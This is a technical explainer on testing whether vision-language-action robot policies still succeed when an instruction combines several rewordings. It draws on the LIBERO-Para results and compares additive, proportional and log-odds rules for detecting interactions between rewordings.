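# Testing language-conditioned robots with combined rewordings of an instruction

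## How robots are tested on reworded instructions

Paraphrase testing measures whether a robot that carries out a written instruction still does so when someone rewords it. These robots run on a *language-conditioned policy*, a controller that chooses actions from camera images, the position of the robot's arm and gripper, and an instruction such as "Turn on the stove". Most tests either change one thing about the instruction at a time or rewrite the whole sentence without tracking what changed. A person in a kitchen might combine several changes by asking "Could you carefully switch on the cooktop?", which has a new verb, a new noun, an added adverb and the form of a question. The practical problem is whether tests of each change alone can predict what the robot will do when an instruction combines several.

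### From a sentence to a movement

Many current language-conditioned policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). A VLA combines a vision-language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of images and text, with a component that outputs movements. The network takes in the current camera images and the instruction, combines them into one internal representation, and converts that into numbers that specify where the robot's hand should move and whether it should grip. The robot moves, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or time runs out.

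VLAs differ mostly in how they produce movements. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the main benchmark for reworded robot instructions, describes early VLAs that generated actions as tokens one after another, much as a chatbot generates words. The later OpenVLA-OFT predicts a whole chunk of actions in a single pass. π0.5 couples the vision-language model to a separate "action expert", which starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a smooth sequence of movements. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) lists seven public policies that use at least four such mechanisms between them. In all of these designs, any link between the word "stove" and an object on the table comes from training rather than from a programmer's instructions.

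That training usually has two stages. Developers first train the policy on a large and varied body of robot data (more than 10,000 hours for π0.5, according to Kim and colleagues). They then *fine-tune* it by continuing the training on a small set of demonstrations from the place where the robot will work. Most of the tests discussed here are based on LIBERO, a simulated environment for which human experts recorded 50 demonstrations per task by steering the arm with a 3D mouse (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, *LIBERO*, 2023). Fine-tuning adjusts the network until its predicted action at each recorded moment is close to what the human did. *Libra-VLA* (2026) puts the LIBERO training data at 1,693 episodes and 273,465 frames, recorded ten times a second. That is about 7.6 hours of motion, or 16 seconds per episode.

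This is very little data, and its language is even more limited. Each task comes with one sentence, and in the group of tasks that Kim and colleagues study, each object has one name throughout. A policy fine-tuned on these demonstrations is trained on "stove" many times but never on "hob". The training objective doesn't penalise it for treating the sentence as an arbitrary label, and an early result suggests that such a label is sometimes enough. Liu and colleagues replaced the task descriptions with strings like "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in how well their policies learned. They used small networks from before the VLA era and tested only long tasks, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it does show that a policy can score well on familiar sentences without using their meaning.

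### Trials, success rates and LIBERO-Goal

LIBERO is a simulator with a robot arm, household objects and 130 ready-made tasks. A file for each task specifies the objects, their starting positions and the goal, which is a list of conditions such as "the top drawer is open" and "the bowl is in the top drawer". In one *trial* (or episode), the simulator sets out the objects, the policy receives the instruction, and the arm moves. The trial counts as a success if every goal condition becomes true before the step limit, which Liu and colleagues set at 600 in their own test runs. The *success rate* is the share of trials that succeed:

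$$SR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

where *N* is the number of trials and *s*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The measure is blunt. A robot that reaches the right knob and fumbles it scores the same zero as a robot that sets off towards the wine rack.

The set-up is convenient for language tests because its goal conditions depend on the objects, not on the wording of the instruction. A tester can therefore replace "Turn on the stove" with "Switch on the stove", change nothing else, and score the trial the same way.

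The standard LIBERO evaluation reuses the training sentences, so its scores don't measure how well policies handle rewording. Policies also now score so close to the maximum that the results barely distinguish them. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six publicly released systems with 50 trials per task, repeated the whole evaluation under three random seeds, and got average success rates between 96.5% and 98.1%.

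The evaluation covers four suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Object, each task involves picking up a different object. In LIBERO-Spatial, the position of a bowl matters, and LIBERO-Long has longer tasks. The fourth suite, LIBERO-Goal, is the one suited to language tests because all ten of its tasks begin from the same scene, with the same stove, cabinet, rack, plate, bowl, wine bottle and cream cheese in the same places. The robot may have to turn on the stove, put the bowl on the stove, open the middle drawer of the cabinet or put the wine bottle on the rack, and it can identify the task only from the instruction, not from the starting images.

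*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports experiments that replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 still succeeded in 56.2% of trials and its predecessor π0 in 43.4%, presumably because the policies could infer much of the task from the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 10.8% and π0 in 2.2%. A robot that always performed the same one of the ten tasks would score 10%, so π0.5 did about as well as expected for a policy with no instruction.

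One other result is harder to reconcile with the generic-command figures. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction and reported a significant loss only on LIBERO-Long. They tested a different policy, but all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks start from the same scene, so it is hard to see how the policy could have picked the right task without an instruction. The generic-command figures seem the better guide to LIBERO-Goal.

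### One change or several

A *paraphrase operation* is one identifiable change in wording that keeps the requested task the same, such as replacing a noun with a synonym. A *single-operation test* uses instructions that each differ from the original by one operation. A *compound paraphrase* differs from the original by two or more operations.

Where the changes occur in the sentence also matters. Kim and colleagues divide an instruction into an *action axis* (how the sentence expresses what to do) and an *object axis* (how it names the object to act on). A *within-axis compound* applies all its operations to one axis, while a *cross-axis compound* changes both.

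| Instruction | Change from the original | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | None | Original |
| Switch on the stove | Verb synonym | Single operation |
| Carefully turn on the stove | Added adverb | Single operation |
| Turn on the cooktop | Noun synonym | Single operation |
| Carefully switch on the stove | Added adverb and verb synonym | Within-axis compound (action) |
| Switch on the cooktop | Verb synonym and noun synonym | Cross-axis compound |

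Whether a rewording counts as one operation or several depends on the tester's list of operations. Kim and colleagues treat "Is the stove heating up?" as a single operation, an indirect request phrased as a question, although the verb changes too. This is a reasonable convention, but testers with different lists could disagree about whether a sentence is a compound.

The task must also stay the same when the instruction is reworded. If a tester changes which object the robot should grasp, the robot may fail because the task is unfamiliar, and the test no longer isolates the effect of wording. Kim and colleagues make this criticism of LangGap, another 2026 benchmark.

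### Earlier tests rewrote whole sentences

Two early tests, CALVIN (2021) and LADEV (2024), gave robots rephrased instructions. According to Kim and colleagues, both treated each paraphrase as a new sentence and did not sort the rewordings by linguistic type.

Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) did much the same in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, with four policies on VIMA-Bench, a set of tabletop tasks whose instructions mix words with pictures of the objects. In one of their examples, "Put" one object "on" another becomes "Drop" it "on top of" the other, which changes both the verb and the preposition. If the robot fails, we can't tell whether one change was responsible or it took both, because there is no matching trial with only one of them. Tests like this therefore can't show how the effects of rewordings combine.

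Parekh and colleagues found mostly small losses from rewording. Their strongest policy's success rate fell from 79.3% to 78.6% on the easiest level, and the largest drop for any policy at any level was 14.4 points. These losses may be small because the policies make little use of the words, so they don't establish that rewording is a minor problem. When the researchers replaced the words with nonsense and left the pictures in place, the policies still succeeded in 44% to 57% of trials on the easiest level, well above chance.

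The more recent benchmarks LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, both from 2025, and LIBERO-X, from 2026, include rewording alongside other disturbances, such as changes of camera angle or lighting. According to Kim and colleagues, each covers between two and five types of paraphrase and controls the wording only partially.

In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues rewrote instructions to make them richer and more complex. Rewording lowered the success rate by an average of 25.3 percentage points across ten policies, the second smallest loss among seven disturbances. Losses varied widely between policies. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, and the older OpenVLA from 76.5% to 26.8%. Fei and colleagues doubted that the milder losses reflected good language skills, so they named a different object in the same scene and changed the goal to match. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry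 on with the original task.

So a small drop in success under rewording has two possible explanations, and a test can separate them only if the robot needs the instruction to do the task. This may be part of why the benchmarks disagree. Wang and colleagues ran the same six systems on the language portion of LIBERO-Plus and on LIBERO-Para, which uses only LIBERO-Goal. Average success was 84.3% on the LIBERO-Plus portion and 70.9% on LIBERO-Para. The rankings agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Cosmos Policy, which builds on a video-prediction model, ranked second on one test and fifth on the other. With six systems, the correlation describes only these systems, but anyone who quotes a single figure for "language robustness" should say which set of rewordings produced it.

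### The question LIBERO-Para left open

LIBERO-Para added the control that the earlier tests lacked. It contains 4,092 rewordings of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, labelled by operation. Kim and colleagues tested seven policy configurations on them, and these lost between 23 and 52 points. Some of the rewordings combine operations from different axes, such as "Switch on the cooktop". None deliberately combines operations within one axis, because the design allows at most one operation per axis.

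Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that people may combine a synonym with an adverb, or restructure a sentence and also make the request indirect. They write that such combinations "may pose greater challenges to VLA models", but leave testing them to future work. LIBERO-Para therefore has no measurements for instructions like "Carefully switch on the stove", and the claim that this combination is harder than either change alone is, for now, a plausible guess.

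There are two separate reasons why single-operation tests might mislead about such a sentence, and it is easy to run them together.

Losses from separate rewordings can add up when the rewordings are combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy succeeds in 95% of trials with the original instruction, 85% with a verb synonym and 90% with an added adverb. If the losses of 10 and 5 points add up, the policy will succeed in 80% of trials with both changes together. A tester who requires 85% would pass the policy on each single change, but it would fall short of that threshold on the combined rewording, which is still an ordinary sentence. The combined loss is no larger than the sum of the separate losses, so the tester could have predicted it from the single-change results.

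The second is that a combination can be worse than accumulation predicts. If the compound in the example succeeded in only 60% of trials, the two changes' separate losses would leave 20 points of the loss unexplained. This difference between the result of a combination and the result predicted from its parts is an *interaction*. Its size depends on the rule used for the prediction, and adding the losses is only one such rule. An interaction can also make the combined loss smaller than the sum, as happens when both changes cause failures in the same trials.

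Two rewordings might interact harmfully if each removes a different clue to the task. Among the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, "turn on" appears in one and "stove" in three. A policy that matches familiar words could still identify the task from "Turn on the cooktop", because only one instruction contains "turn on". Given "Switch on the stove", it might choose correctly among the three stove tasks. "Switch on the cooktop" removes both clues. "Carefully switch on the stove" keeps the noun, so there is less reason to expect a harmful interaction, though an unfamiliar adverb might still cause a policy that was already choosing among three tasks to pick the wrong one. This mechanism is conjecture. Single-operation results are enough to estimate accumulated losses, but detecting an interaction requires testing the combined instruction.

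## What happens when the action and the object are reworded together

LIBERO-Para offers the most direct evidence on combined rewordings because it tests the same changes alone and in pairs. Kim and colleagues defined ten operations that reword the action and three that reword the object. They tested each operation alone and every action operation with every object operation, which gives 13 types of single rewording and 30 types of combined rewording, or 43 in total.

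### The grid

| Axis | Operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Added adverb | Gently open the middle drawer |
| Action | Common verb synonym | Pull the middle drawer |
| Action | Contextual verb synonym | Access the middle drawer |
| Action | Coordination | Find the cabinet, then open the middle drawer |
| Action | Subordination | Open the middle drawer in order to access the contents |
| Action | Statement of need | I want the middle drawer open |
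| Action | Embedded command | Can you open the middle drawer? |
| Action | Permission request | Can I have access to the middle drawer? |
| Action | Question | Do we know the contents of the middle drawer? |
| Action | Hint | The middle drawer is still closed |
| Object | Added descriptor | Turn on the kitchen stove |
| Object | Common noun synonym | Turn on the range |
| Object | Contextual noun synonym | Turn on the cooking surface |

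The examples are adapted from Kim and colleagues. A "common" synonym, which they call "habitual", is a generally accepted substitute. A "contextual" synonym, such as "container" for "bowl", works only in the right setting.

A language model wrote the rewordings, and between 74 and 100 of them remained in each cell after filtering. Of the 4,092 in total, 870 change only the action, 259 change only the object and 2,963 change both.

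The operations differ in how much they leave the robot to infer. "Can you open the middle drawer?" still contains the original command, but with "The middle drawer is still closed", the robot has to infer that the speaker wants the drawer open. When 15 people judged a sample of 205 rewordings, a majority accepted all but one as requests for the original task, but the disagreements clustered around indirect forms like these. Some of the failures on hints may therefore come from sentences that people also find ambiguous.

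### Success rates for the seven policies

Kim and colleagues tested seven configurations of five models. OpenVLA-OFT appears twice, once fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal alone and once on all four LIBERO suites ("mixed"). π0.5 also appears twice. For the "expert-only" version, the researchers froze the vision-language model and trained only the action expert. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has the same broad design as π0.5. VLA-Adapter and X-VLA are much smaller, and VLA-Adapter had no earlier training on robot data. The researchers ran each instruction with five random seeds, for a total of about 143,000 trials.

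| Policy | Parameters (billions) | Original instructions (%) | LIBERO-Para (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 22.8 |
| π0.5 | 3.3 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (mixed) | 7.5 | 96.1 | 63.7 | 32.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (goal) | 7.5 | 97.9 | 64.7 | 33.2 |
| X-VLA | 0.9 | 97.8 | 62.1 | 35.7 |
| π0.5 (expert-only) | 3.3 | 78.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.6 | 98.2 | 46.3 | 51.9 |

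When the action and the object were reworded together, the average score fell from 95.0% to 60.5%. Scores on the original instructions predicted the losses poorly, as VLA-Adapter had the second-highest original score and lost the most. Model size didn't determine the results either, since X-VLA scored within three points of a model eight times as large.

Two of the comparisons test whether training on more tasks or freezing the vision-language model helps. The mixed version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on four times as many tasks as the goal version and lost almost exactly as much performance. Adding tasks doesn't seem to help much with synonyms if the new tasks don't use new names for the same objects. The expert-only π0.5, whose vision-language model was frozen, did far worse than the full version on both sets of instructions, although freezing might be expected to protect what the model already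 knew about language. That comparison is hard to interpret because the frozen version was already failing one familiar task in five.

Other groups later found similar success rates. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured 46.8% for VLA-Adapter, half a point from the original result, and 73.6% for a π0.5 whose action expert they had retrained. They also tested the 0.45-billion-parameter SmolVLA, which fell from 72.0% to 4.5%. The six systems that Wang and colleagues ran under three seeds scored between 51.2% and 82.2%. The highest score came from UnifoLM-VLA-0, which wasn't among the original seven.

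### How much of the loss comes from combinations

These totals mostly reflect combined rewordings, because 72% of the rewordings change both the action and the object. That share results from the design of the grid, which has 30 combined cells and 13 single ones. It doesn't measure how often people combine changes when they talk to robots. A different mix of sentences would give different totals.

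Averaging the success rates that Kim and colleagues chart for each policy and object type gives about 81% for single-operation instructions and 53% for compounds. This comparison isn't quite fair, because two thirds of the compounds replace the noun and only one in seven of the single-operation instructions do. The table below separates the effect of compounding from that of replacing the noun. Its figures are averages over the seven policies, reconstructed from published values and rounded to whole percentages.

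| Object wording | Original action wording (%) | Reworded action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original noun | 95 | 82 |
| Descriptor added to the noun | 94 | 75 |
| Noun replaced by a synonym | 71 | 41 |

Adding a descriptor such as "kitchen" to an otherwise unchanged sentence barely lowers the success rate. Changing only the noun lowers it by about 24 points, and when the action wording changes too, the average policy succeeds less than half the time. The right-hand column covers everything from an added adverb to a hint, so it doesn't show the large differences between combinations.

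### Particular combinations

In the published cell values, average success was 90.8% with an added adverb alone and 80.2% with coordination alone, as in "Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer". It was 71.8% with common noun synonyms and 70.3% with contextual ones. The last two figures are surprisingly close, given that a contextual synonym such as "container" is a vaguer name for a bowl than a common synonym would be. Both may be unfamiliar words to a policy that learned one name per object.

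Success was lowest when an indirect request also replaced the noun with a synonym. The success rate was 31.5% for questions with contextual noun synonyms, such as "Is the spread supposed to go in the container?", and 30.4% for hints with common noun synonyms, the lowest average in the grid. All seven policies fell below 50% in their hardest compound cells.

The figure for hints is slightly inconsistent. In a separate table of examples, Kim and colleagues label two sentences as hints with a common noun synonym but give them different success rates, 33.2% and 31.6%. The table must list cell averages rather than results for individual sentences, because it gives 90.8% for "carefully" in three different tasks. Mislabelling seems the most likely explanation. One of the sentences is "Is the range hot yet?", which looks like a question, and the other calls a cabinet a "storage unit", which looks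 like a contextual synonym. If so, the four combinations of a noun synonym with a question or hint all fall between 30.4% and 33.2%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main finding.

To see how much replacing the noun adds to the difficulty of a hint, we need the success rate for hints that keep the original noun. We can estimate this from the published average for all hints, 48.4%, which covers four cells: original noun, added descriptor and the two kinds of synonym. If the synonym cells are both near 31%, the other two must average about 66%. The original-noun cell is probably a little higher, since descriptors tend to lower success when the action wording also changes. So a hint alone lowers the average policy's success by up to about 30 points, and replacing the noun as well cuts the remaining success by roughly half.

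### Why the published averages can mislead

That 48.4% comes from a chart of success by action type. The chart is easy to misuse because each bar averages over all the ways of wording the object, so most of the instructions behind a bar for a reworded action also reword the object. Added adverbs score 70.1% in the chart but 90.8% alone, and coordination scores 57.3% in the chart but 80.2% alone. Even the bar for no action change, at 82.7%, includes instructions with a new noun. Kim and colleagues describe it as the result for the original instruction, but the LIBERO-Goal scores in their results average 95.0%.

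The measured loss from "carefully" is about four points, but someone who took the 70.1% as the effect of an adverb would put it at 25. Using that figure to predict the effect of a combination would make the error worse. The 25 points already include the loss from new nouns, so adding the loss from a noun synonym would count that loss twice.

The same caution applies to the main finding about objects. Kim and colleagues report that paraphrasing the object lowers success by 19.8 to 51.0 points, "even through common synonyms". Those gaps are between all instructions that keep the noun and all that replace it, regardless of how the action is worded. The average gap is 35 points, while a noun synonym alone lowers success by about 24 points.

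### A sharp break in some policies, a gradual decline in others

Kim and colleagues also distinguish two patterns of failure in the policies' grids. For OpenVLA-OFT and VLA-Adapter, most of the drop in performance comes as soon as the noun changes. π0.5, X-VLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 decline more gradually as the wording of either the action or the object moves away from the original.

| Policy | Success, noun kept (%) | Success, noun replaced (%) | Gap (points) | Failures far from the successful path (%) |
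|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (mixed) | 90.4 | 39.4 | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (goal) | 90.0 | 41.7 | 48.3 | 95.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 66.2 | 29.1 | 37.1 | 92.2 |
| X-VLA | 80.2 | 46.1 | 34.1 | 86.3 |
| π0.5 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 32.5 | 91.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.4 | 63.8 | 25.6 | 92.5 |
| π0.5 (expert-only) | 50.0 | 30.2 | 19.8 | 79.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT shows a clear break between instructions that keep the object's noun and those that don't. With the noun in place, both versions of the model succeed about 90% of the time across action wordings that range from an adverb to a hint. X-VLA declines gradually. Averaged over object types, its success falls from 85% with no action change to 44% with hints, which is as steep as its decline across the object wordings.

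VLA-Adapter fits its group less well. Its gap is only three points larger than that of X-VLA, and its success rate also drops sharply along the action axis, from 73% with no action change to 29% with hints. Adding a descriptor to the object lowers its success rate too. Averaged over the action wordings, it succeeds in 73% of trials with the plain noun and 59% with a phrase like "kitchen stove". The small gap for the expert-only π0.5 shouldn't count as a strength, since it starts from 50%.

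The three models that decline gradually all refine random numbers into a movement, as π0.5 does, while OpenVLA-OFT and VLA-Adapter predict the movement directly. Seven configurations are too few to show whether the movement generator explains the gradual decline, because the models also differ in their vision-language components and earlier training.

Kim and colleagues argue that nouns matter so much because a tabletop robot has few actions to choose from and most objects allow only one or two of them, so a policy that recognises the stove can guess that it should turn it on. Objects are more numerous, and the training data gives each one a single name. This explanation fits the results, but part of the effect may be specific to these ten tasks. "Put" appears in seven of the ten instructions, so the instructions differ mainly in their nouns. A new verb could reduce performance much more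 in a kitchen where the robot might have to open, close, wipe or lift the same drawer.

### Where the robots went when they failed

To separate robots that fumbled the right object from robots that went somewhere else, Kim and colleagues analysed the recorded path of the robot's hand in four steps:

1. For each policy and task, they took all the successful runs, reduced each to 50 evenly spaced hand positions and averaged them into a reference path.
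2. They measured how far every run was from this reference with *dynamic time warping*, a method that matches up points on two paths even if the robot moved along them at different speeds.
3. They set a threshold at the largest distance found among the successful runs.
4. They counted a failed run as "near" if it stayed within the threshold and as "far" if it exceeded it.

Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were far from the reference path, depending on the policy. The threshold for "far" was lenient, because even the most unusual success could widen it. Tightening it to exclude the most unusual successes raised the share of far failures further. Imprecise gripping along an otherwise normal path therefore explains few of the failures.

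Kim and colleagues go further and call the far failures "planning-level", meaning that the robot misidentified the task from the outset. The method can't establish this because it compares each failed run only with the path for the requested task, not with the paths for the other nine tasks. A robot that heads for the wine rack instead of the stove will be far from the reference path, but so will one that hovers in the middle of the table. The method also gives one distance for the whole run, so it doesn't show when the paths separated. A robot might reach for the correct bowl, knock it over and wander for the rest of the run, and this could also count as a planning failure.

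Yin and Zhang found some evidence against the simplest version of this reading. They gave three policies the opening camera images of each task with a reworded instruction, then compared the first movements each policy predicted with those it predicted for the ten original instructions. The closest match was the correct task in 94% of cases for π0.5, 68% for VLA-Adapter and 52% for SmolVLA, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet on the same rewordings, VLA-Adapter completed only 56% of the tasks and SmolVLA 7%. Many of SmolVLA's failures, at least, must have begun with a movement that resembled the right one.

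It is unclear how far this applies to combined rewordings. Yin and Zhang wrote one rewording per task for this test, and most of them keep the familiar nouns, as in "Switch the stove on" or "Place the bottle of wine onto the rack". In LIBERO-Para, instructions that replace the noun cause most of the trouble, and a policy could well lose track of the task in those cases. Robots usually leave the normal path when they fail, but it is not yet known how often they do so because they have picked the wrong task.

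### Limits of the evidence

All the LIBERO-Para results come from simulation, and Kim and colleagues note that they need checking on physical robots. The closest thing to a check so far is a pilot by Yin and Zhang with a real arm and six tasks. The standard VLA-Adapter failed every trial, even with the original instructions, so its trials couldn't show whether rewording hurts performance. Yin and Zhang's version, modified to handle language better, succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with the original wording and 12 of 30 with new wording.

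The whole difference comes from one of the three tasks that the robot could do. In the other two, Yin and Zhang changed only "pick up" to "grasp", and the robot succeeded five times out of five with either verb. In the third, they also changed "the leftmost cube" to "the cube that is leftmost", and success fell from five out of five to two out of five. But with five trials this could easily be chance, and nobody tested the new noun phrase by itself on that task.

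The 4,092 sentences cover a narrow range of language because they all derive from ten instructions about seven objects in one scene. A cell with 100 sentences contains about ten versions of each instruction, often with the same few synonyms. If a policy handles one substitute for "bowl" badly, that affects a large part of the row. Kim and colleagues report averages over the five seeds without standard deviations, so differences of a few points between cells may be due to chance.

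The steep losses in cross-axis compounds also can't replace the missing measurements of within-axis compounds, because most of those losses involve a new noun, and a compound within the action axis keeps the original noun.

Kim and colleagues write that the combined cells make it possible to study whether the two axes have "independent or interaction effects". They don't report a test of this. Their results show that combinations often fail where the separate changes mostly succeed, but not whether the losses added up or the changes interacted.

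## How to tell whether a combination is worse than its parts

To find out whether two rewordings interact, a tester needs four success rates from the same policy and tasks: one for the original instruction, one for each rewording alone and one for both together. The tester uses the first three to predict the fourth, then compares the prediction with the result. In LIBERO-Para, some reasonable methods of prediction make the combination look worse than its parts, and one makes it look better.

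### Three rules for the prediction

Let *p*₀₀ be the success rate with the original instruction, *p*₁₀ the rate with only the action reworded, *p*₀₁ the rate with only the object reworded, and *p*₁₁ the rate with both reworded.

The *additive* rule subtracts both losses from the original rate:

$$p_{11}^{\text{add}} = p_{00} - (p_{00} - p_{10}) - (p_{00} - p_{01}) = p_{10} + p_{01} - p_{00}$$

The *proportional* rule works with shares. If a new noun alone preserves 80% of the successes, the rule assumes that it also preserves 80% of the successes that remain after the action is reworded:

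$$p_{11}^{\text{prop}} = \frac{p_{10} \times p_{01}}{p_{00}}$$

The *log-odds* rule works with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A success rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The rule assumes that each rewording divides the odds by a fixed factor:

$$\text{odds}_{11} = \frac{\text{odds}_{10} \times \text{odds}_{01}}{\text{odds}_{00}}, \qquad p_{11}^{\text{log}} = \frac{\text{odds}_{11}}{1 + \text{odds}_{11}}$$

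Its name comes from the fact that dividing odds is the same as subtracting their logarithms.

An interaction is negative when the observed *p*₁₁ is below the prediction.

When both rewordings lower the success rate, the proportional rule always predicts a higher rate than the additive rule. The difference is the product of the two losses divided by the original rate, which is tiny for mild rewordings. For the invented rates used earlier (95% originally, 85% and 90% with single changes), the proportional rule predicts 80.5% and the additive rule predicts 80%. The log-odds rule predicts 73%, so its prediction can differ noticeably from the other two even when the losses are small.

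### A hint with a new noun

The hardest cell in the LIBERO-Para grid, which combines a hint with a common noun synonym, shows how far the rules can disagree. Policies averaged 30.4% there, compared with 95.0% on the original instructions and 71.8% with the synonym alone. The earlier estimate for hints alone was about 66% or a little higher, so the table also includes results for 70%.

| Rule | Prediction if hints alone score 66% | Prediction if hints alone score 70% | Observed |
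|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 42.8% | 46.8% | 30.4% |
| Proportional | 49.9% | 52.9% | 30.4% |
| Log-odds | 20.6% | 23.8% | 30.4% |

The combination does worse than the additive and proportional rules predict and better than the log-odds rule predicts. This holds for any hint-alone rate between 54% and 76%, so the uncertainty about that rate doesn't matter much. It also holds if the combined rate is 33.2%, the higher of the figures Kim and colleagues give for this combination.

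The rules disagree because they measure the effect of the new noun differently. The noun lowers success by 23 points when used alone and by about 36 points when used with a hint. That is 24% of the successes in the first case and 54% in the second. But the noun divides the odds of success by 7.5 in the first case, from 19 to about 2.5, and by only 4.4 in the second. A fall from 95% to 72% is very large on the odds scale, so the log-odds rule predicts an even larger drop in success for the combination than the robots showed.

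### The same comparison for single policies

The additive rule gives the same interaction whether the tester averages the seven policies before or after applying it. With the other two rules, averaging first can create or hide an interaction, so it is better to apply them to one policy at a time.

Kim and colleagues chart each policy's results by action type and by object type, which allows a rough version of the test. The table pools all ten ways of rewording the action and both kinds of noun synonym. The figures for a new noun alone and for both changes are estimates that assume an added descriptor does no harm by itself, which is nearly true of the average policy. All figures are percentages.

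| Policy | Original | Action reworded | Noun replaced | Both | Additive prediction | Proportional prediction | Log-odds prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (goal) | 98 | 89 | 59 | 40 | 51 | 54 | 20 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (mixed) | 96 | 90 | 56 | 38 | 50 | 52 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 98 | 89 | 84 | 54 | 75 | 76 | 51 |
| π0.5 (expert-only) | 79 | 59 | 73 | 27 | 53 | 55 | 51 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98 | 73 | 58 | 27 | 32 | 43 | 6 |
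| Average of all seven | 95 | 82 | 71 | 41 | 58 | 61 | 37 |

All five policies do worse than the additive and proportional rules predict. On the log-odds scale, both versions of OpenVLA-OFT and VLA-Adapter do better than predicted. The full π0.5 is too close to its log-odds prediction to classify. If a descriptor alone lowered its success rate by five points, that prediction would rise to about 57%, and the policy would go from doing better than predicted to doing worse.

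The expert-only π0.5 shows the clearest interaction because its combined rate is far below all three predictions. It keeps at least three quarters of its original success when either the action or the noun is familiar, but only about a third when neither is.

Added descriptors look harmless in single-operation tests, but they also seem to interact with reworded actions. Policies average 75% with both changes, while the three rules predict 81%, 81% and 79%. The shortfall is only four to six points and comes from some of the policies. When the action is reworded in most of the sentences, adding a descriptor lowers the expert-only π0.5's score from 59% to 42% but doesn't lower OpenVLA-OFT's.

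### Which rule suits which decision

The additive rule suits decisions about deployment, where the harm depends on how many requests fail. Someone who expected 43 successes in every 100 hints that use a new noun would get 30, and those 13 extra failures do the same harm regardless of how the odds compare.

The proportional rule would hold if a policy recognised the action and the object in independent steps, and each rewording made one of those steps fail a certain share of the time. The success rates would then multiply. A departure from the rule is evidence that the policy doesn't work this way.

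The log-odds rule is useful for comparing policies or tasks that start from different success rates, and it is built into logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. It matches a model in which the policy has a hidden safety margin and each rewording uses up a fixed amount of it. Nobody has shown that robot policies work this way, so a log-odds interaction of zero shouldn't reassure anyone who cares about the number of failures.

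It is best to choose the rule before seeing the results, since a tester who chooses afterwards can often get either answer. Reporting all four rates lets readers apply a different rule. In some cases the choice makes no difference. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark with 42 kinds of disturbance, OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% and 94.2% under two non-verbal disturbances separately and 12.5% under both together. From an original rate of 97.1%, the rules give predictions of 67%, 67% and 53% for the combination, so it is much worse than its parts under every rule.

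### Floors and ceilings

Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, and each rule behaves differently near those limits.

The additive rule can predict impossible values. If two rewordings each lower success from 95% to 40%, it predicts −15%, so the combination looks better than expected even if the robot fails every trial. The proportional rule avoids negative predictions, but if it predicts 3%, a harmful interaction can lower success by only three more points. The lowest success rate likely in practice may also be above zero. If two rewordings each make a policy always perform the same LIBERO-Goal task, it will score about 10% on each rewording and on the combination, although the proportional rule predicts 1% for the combination.

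The log-odds rule is most sensitive to small changes in the success rates when they are near 100%. Suppose the original rate in the hint example were 99% instead of 95%, with the other figures unchanged. The proportional prediction would fall from 50% to 48%, and the additive one from 43% to 39%. The log-odds prediction would fall from 21% to 5%, because the original odds would rise from 19 to 99. Many policies score between 96% and 99% on the original LIBERO-Goal instructions, so a handful of failed trials can change whether a combination is judged worse than its parts. At exactly 0% or 100%, the odds are zero or infinite, and the tester has to adjust the counts, usually by adding half a success and half a failure to each condition.

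Ceilings can also make an interaction appear on the other two scales. Suppose the safety-margin picture is correct, and a policy scores 99.5% with the original wording and 97% with either rewording. The log-odds rule then predicts 84% for the combination, while the additive rule predicts 94.5%. Each rewording uses up spare margin without causing many failures, so testing them separately makes the policy look more robust than it is. Combinations are therefore worth testing even when each rewording alone scores close to 100%.

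### The weakest-single gap

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a simpler measure, the *weakest-single gap*, which compares the combination with the worst of its parts:

$$\Delta = p_{11} - \min(p_{10},\, p_{01})$$

For the hint with a new noun, the gap is 30.4 − 66, or about −36 points. The gap is useful to someone who approved a robot based on its worst single test, because it measures how far a combined request falls short of that result. It can be calculated without the original rate and extends easily to three or more changes.

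The gap is a poor test for interactions, however, because it is also negative when losses simply accumulate. If the losses add up, the gap equals minus the loss from the milder change. In the example, the additive rule predicts a gap of −23 points, the whole effect of the noun synonym, and the proportional rule predicts −16. Under either rule, only the part of the gap beyond the predicted figure suggests an interaction. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also warns that a negative gap doesn't by itself show anything more than independent failures accumulating.

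A positive gap is more informative. It means the combination did better than one of its parts, so unless the gap is due to chance, adding the second change must have made the robot succeed on some trials that it would have failed with the first change alone.

### The covariance in LIBERO-Plus

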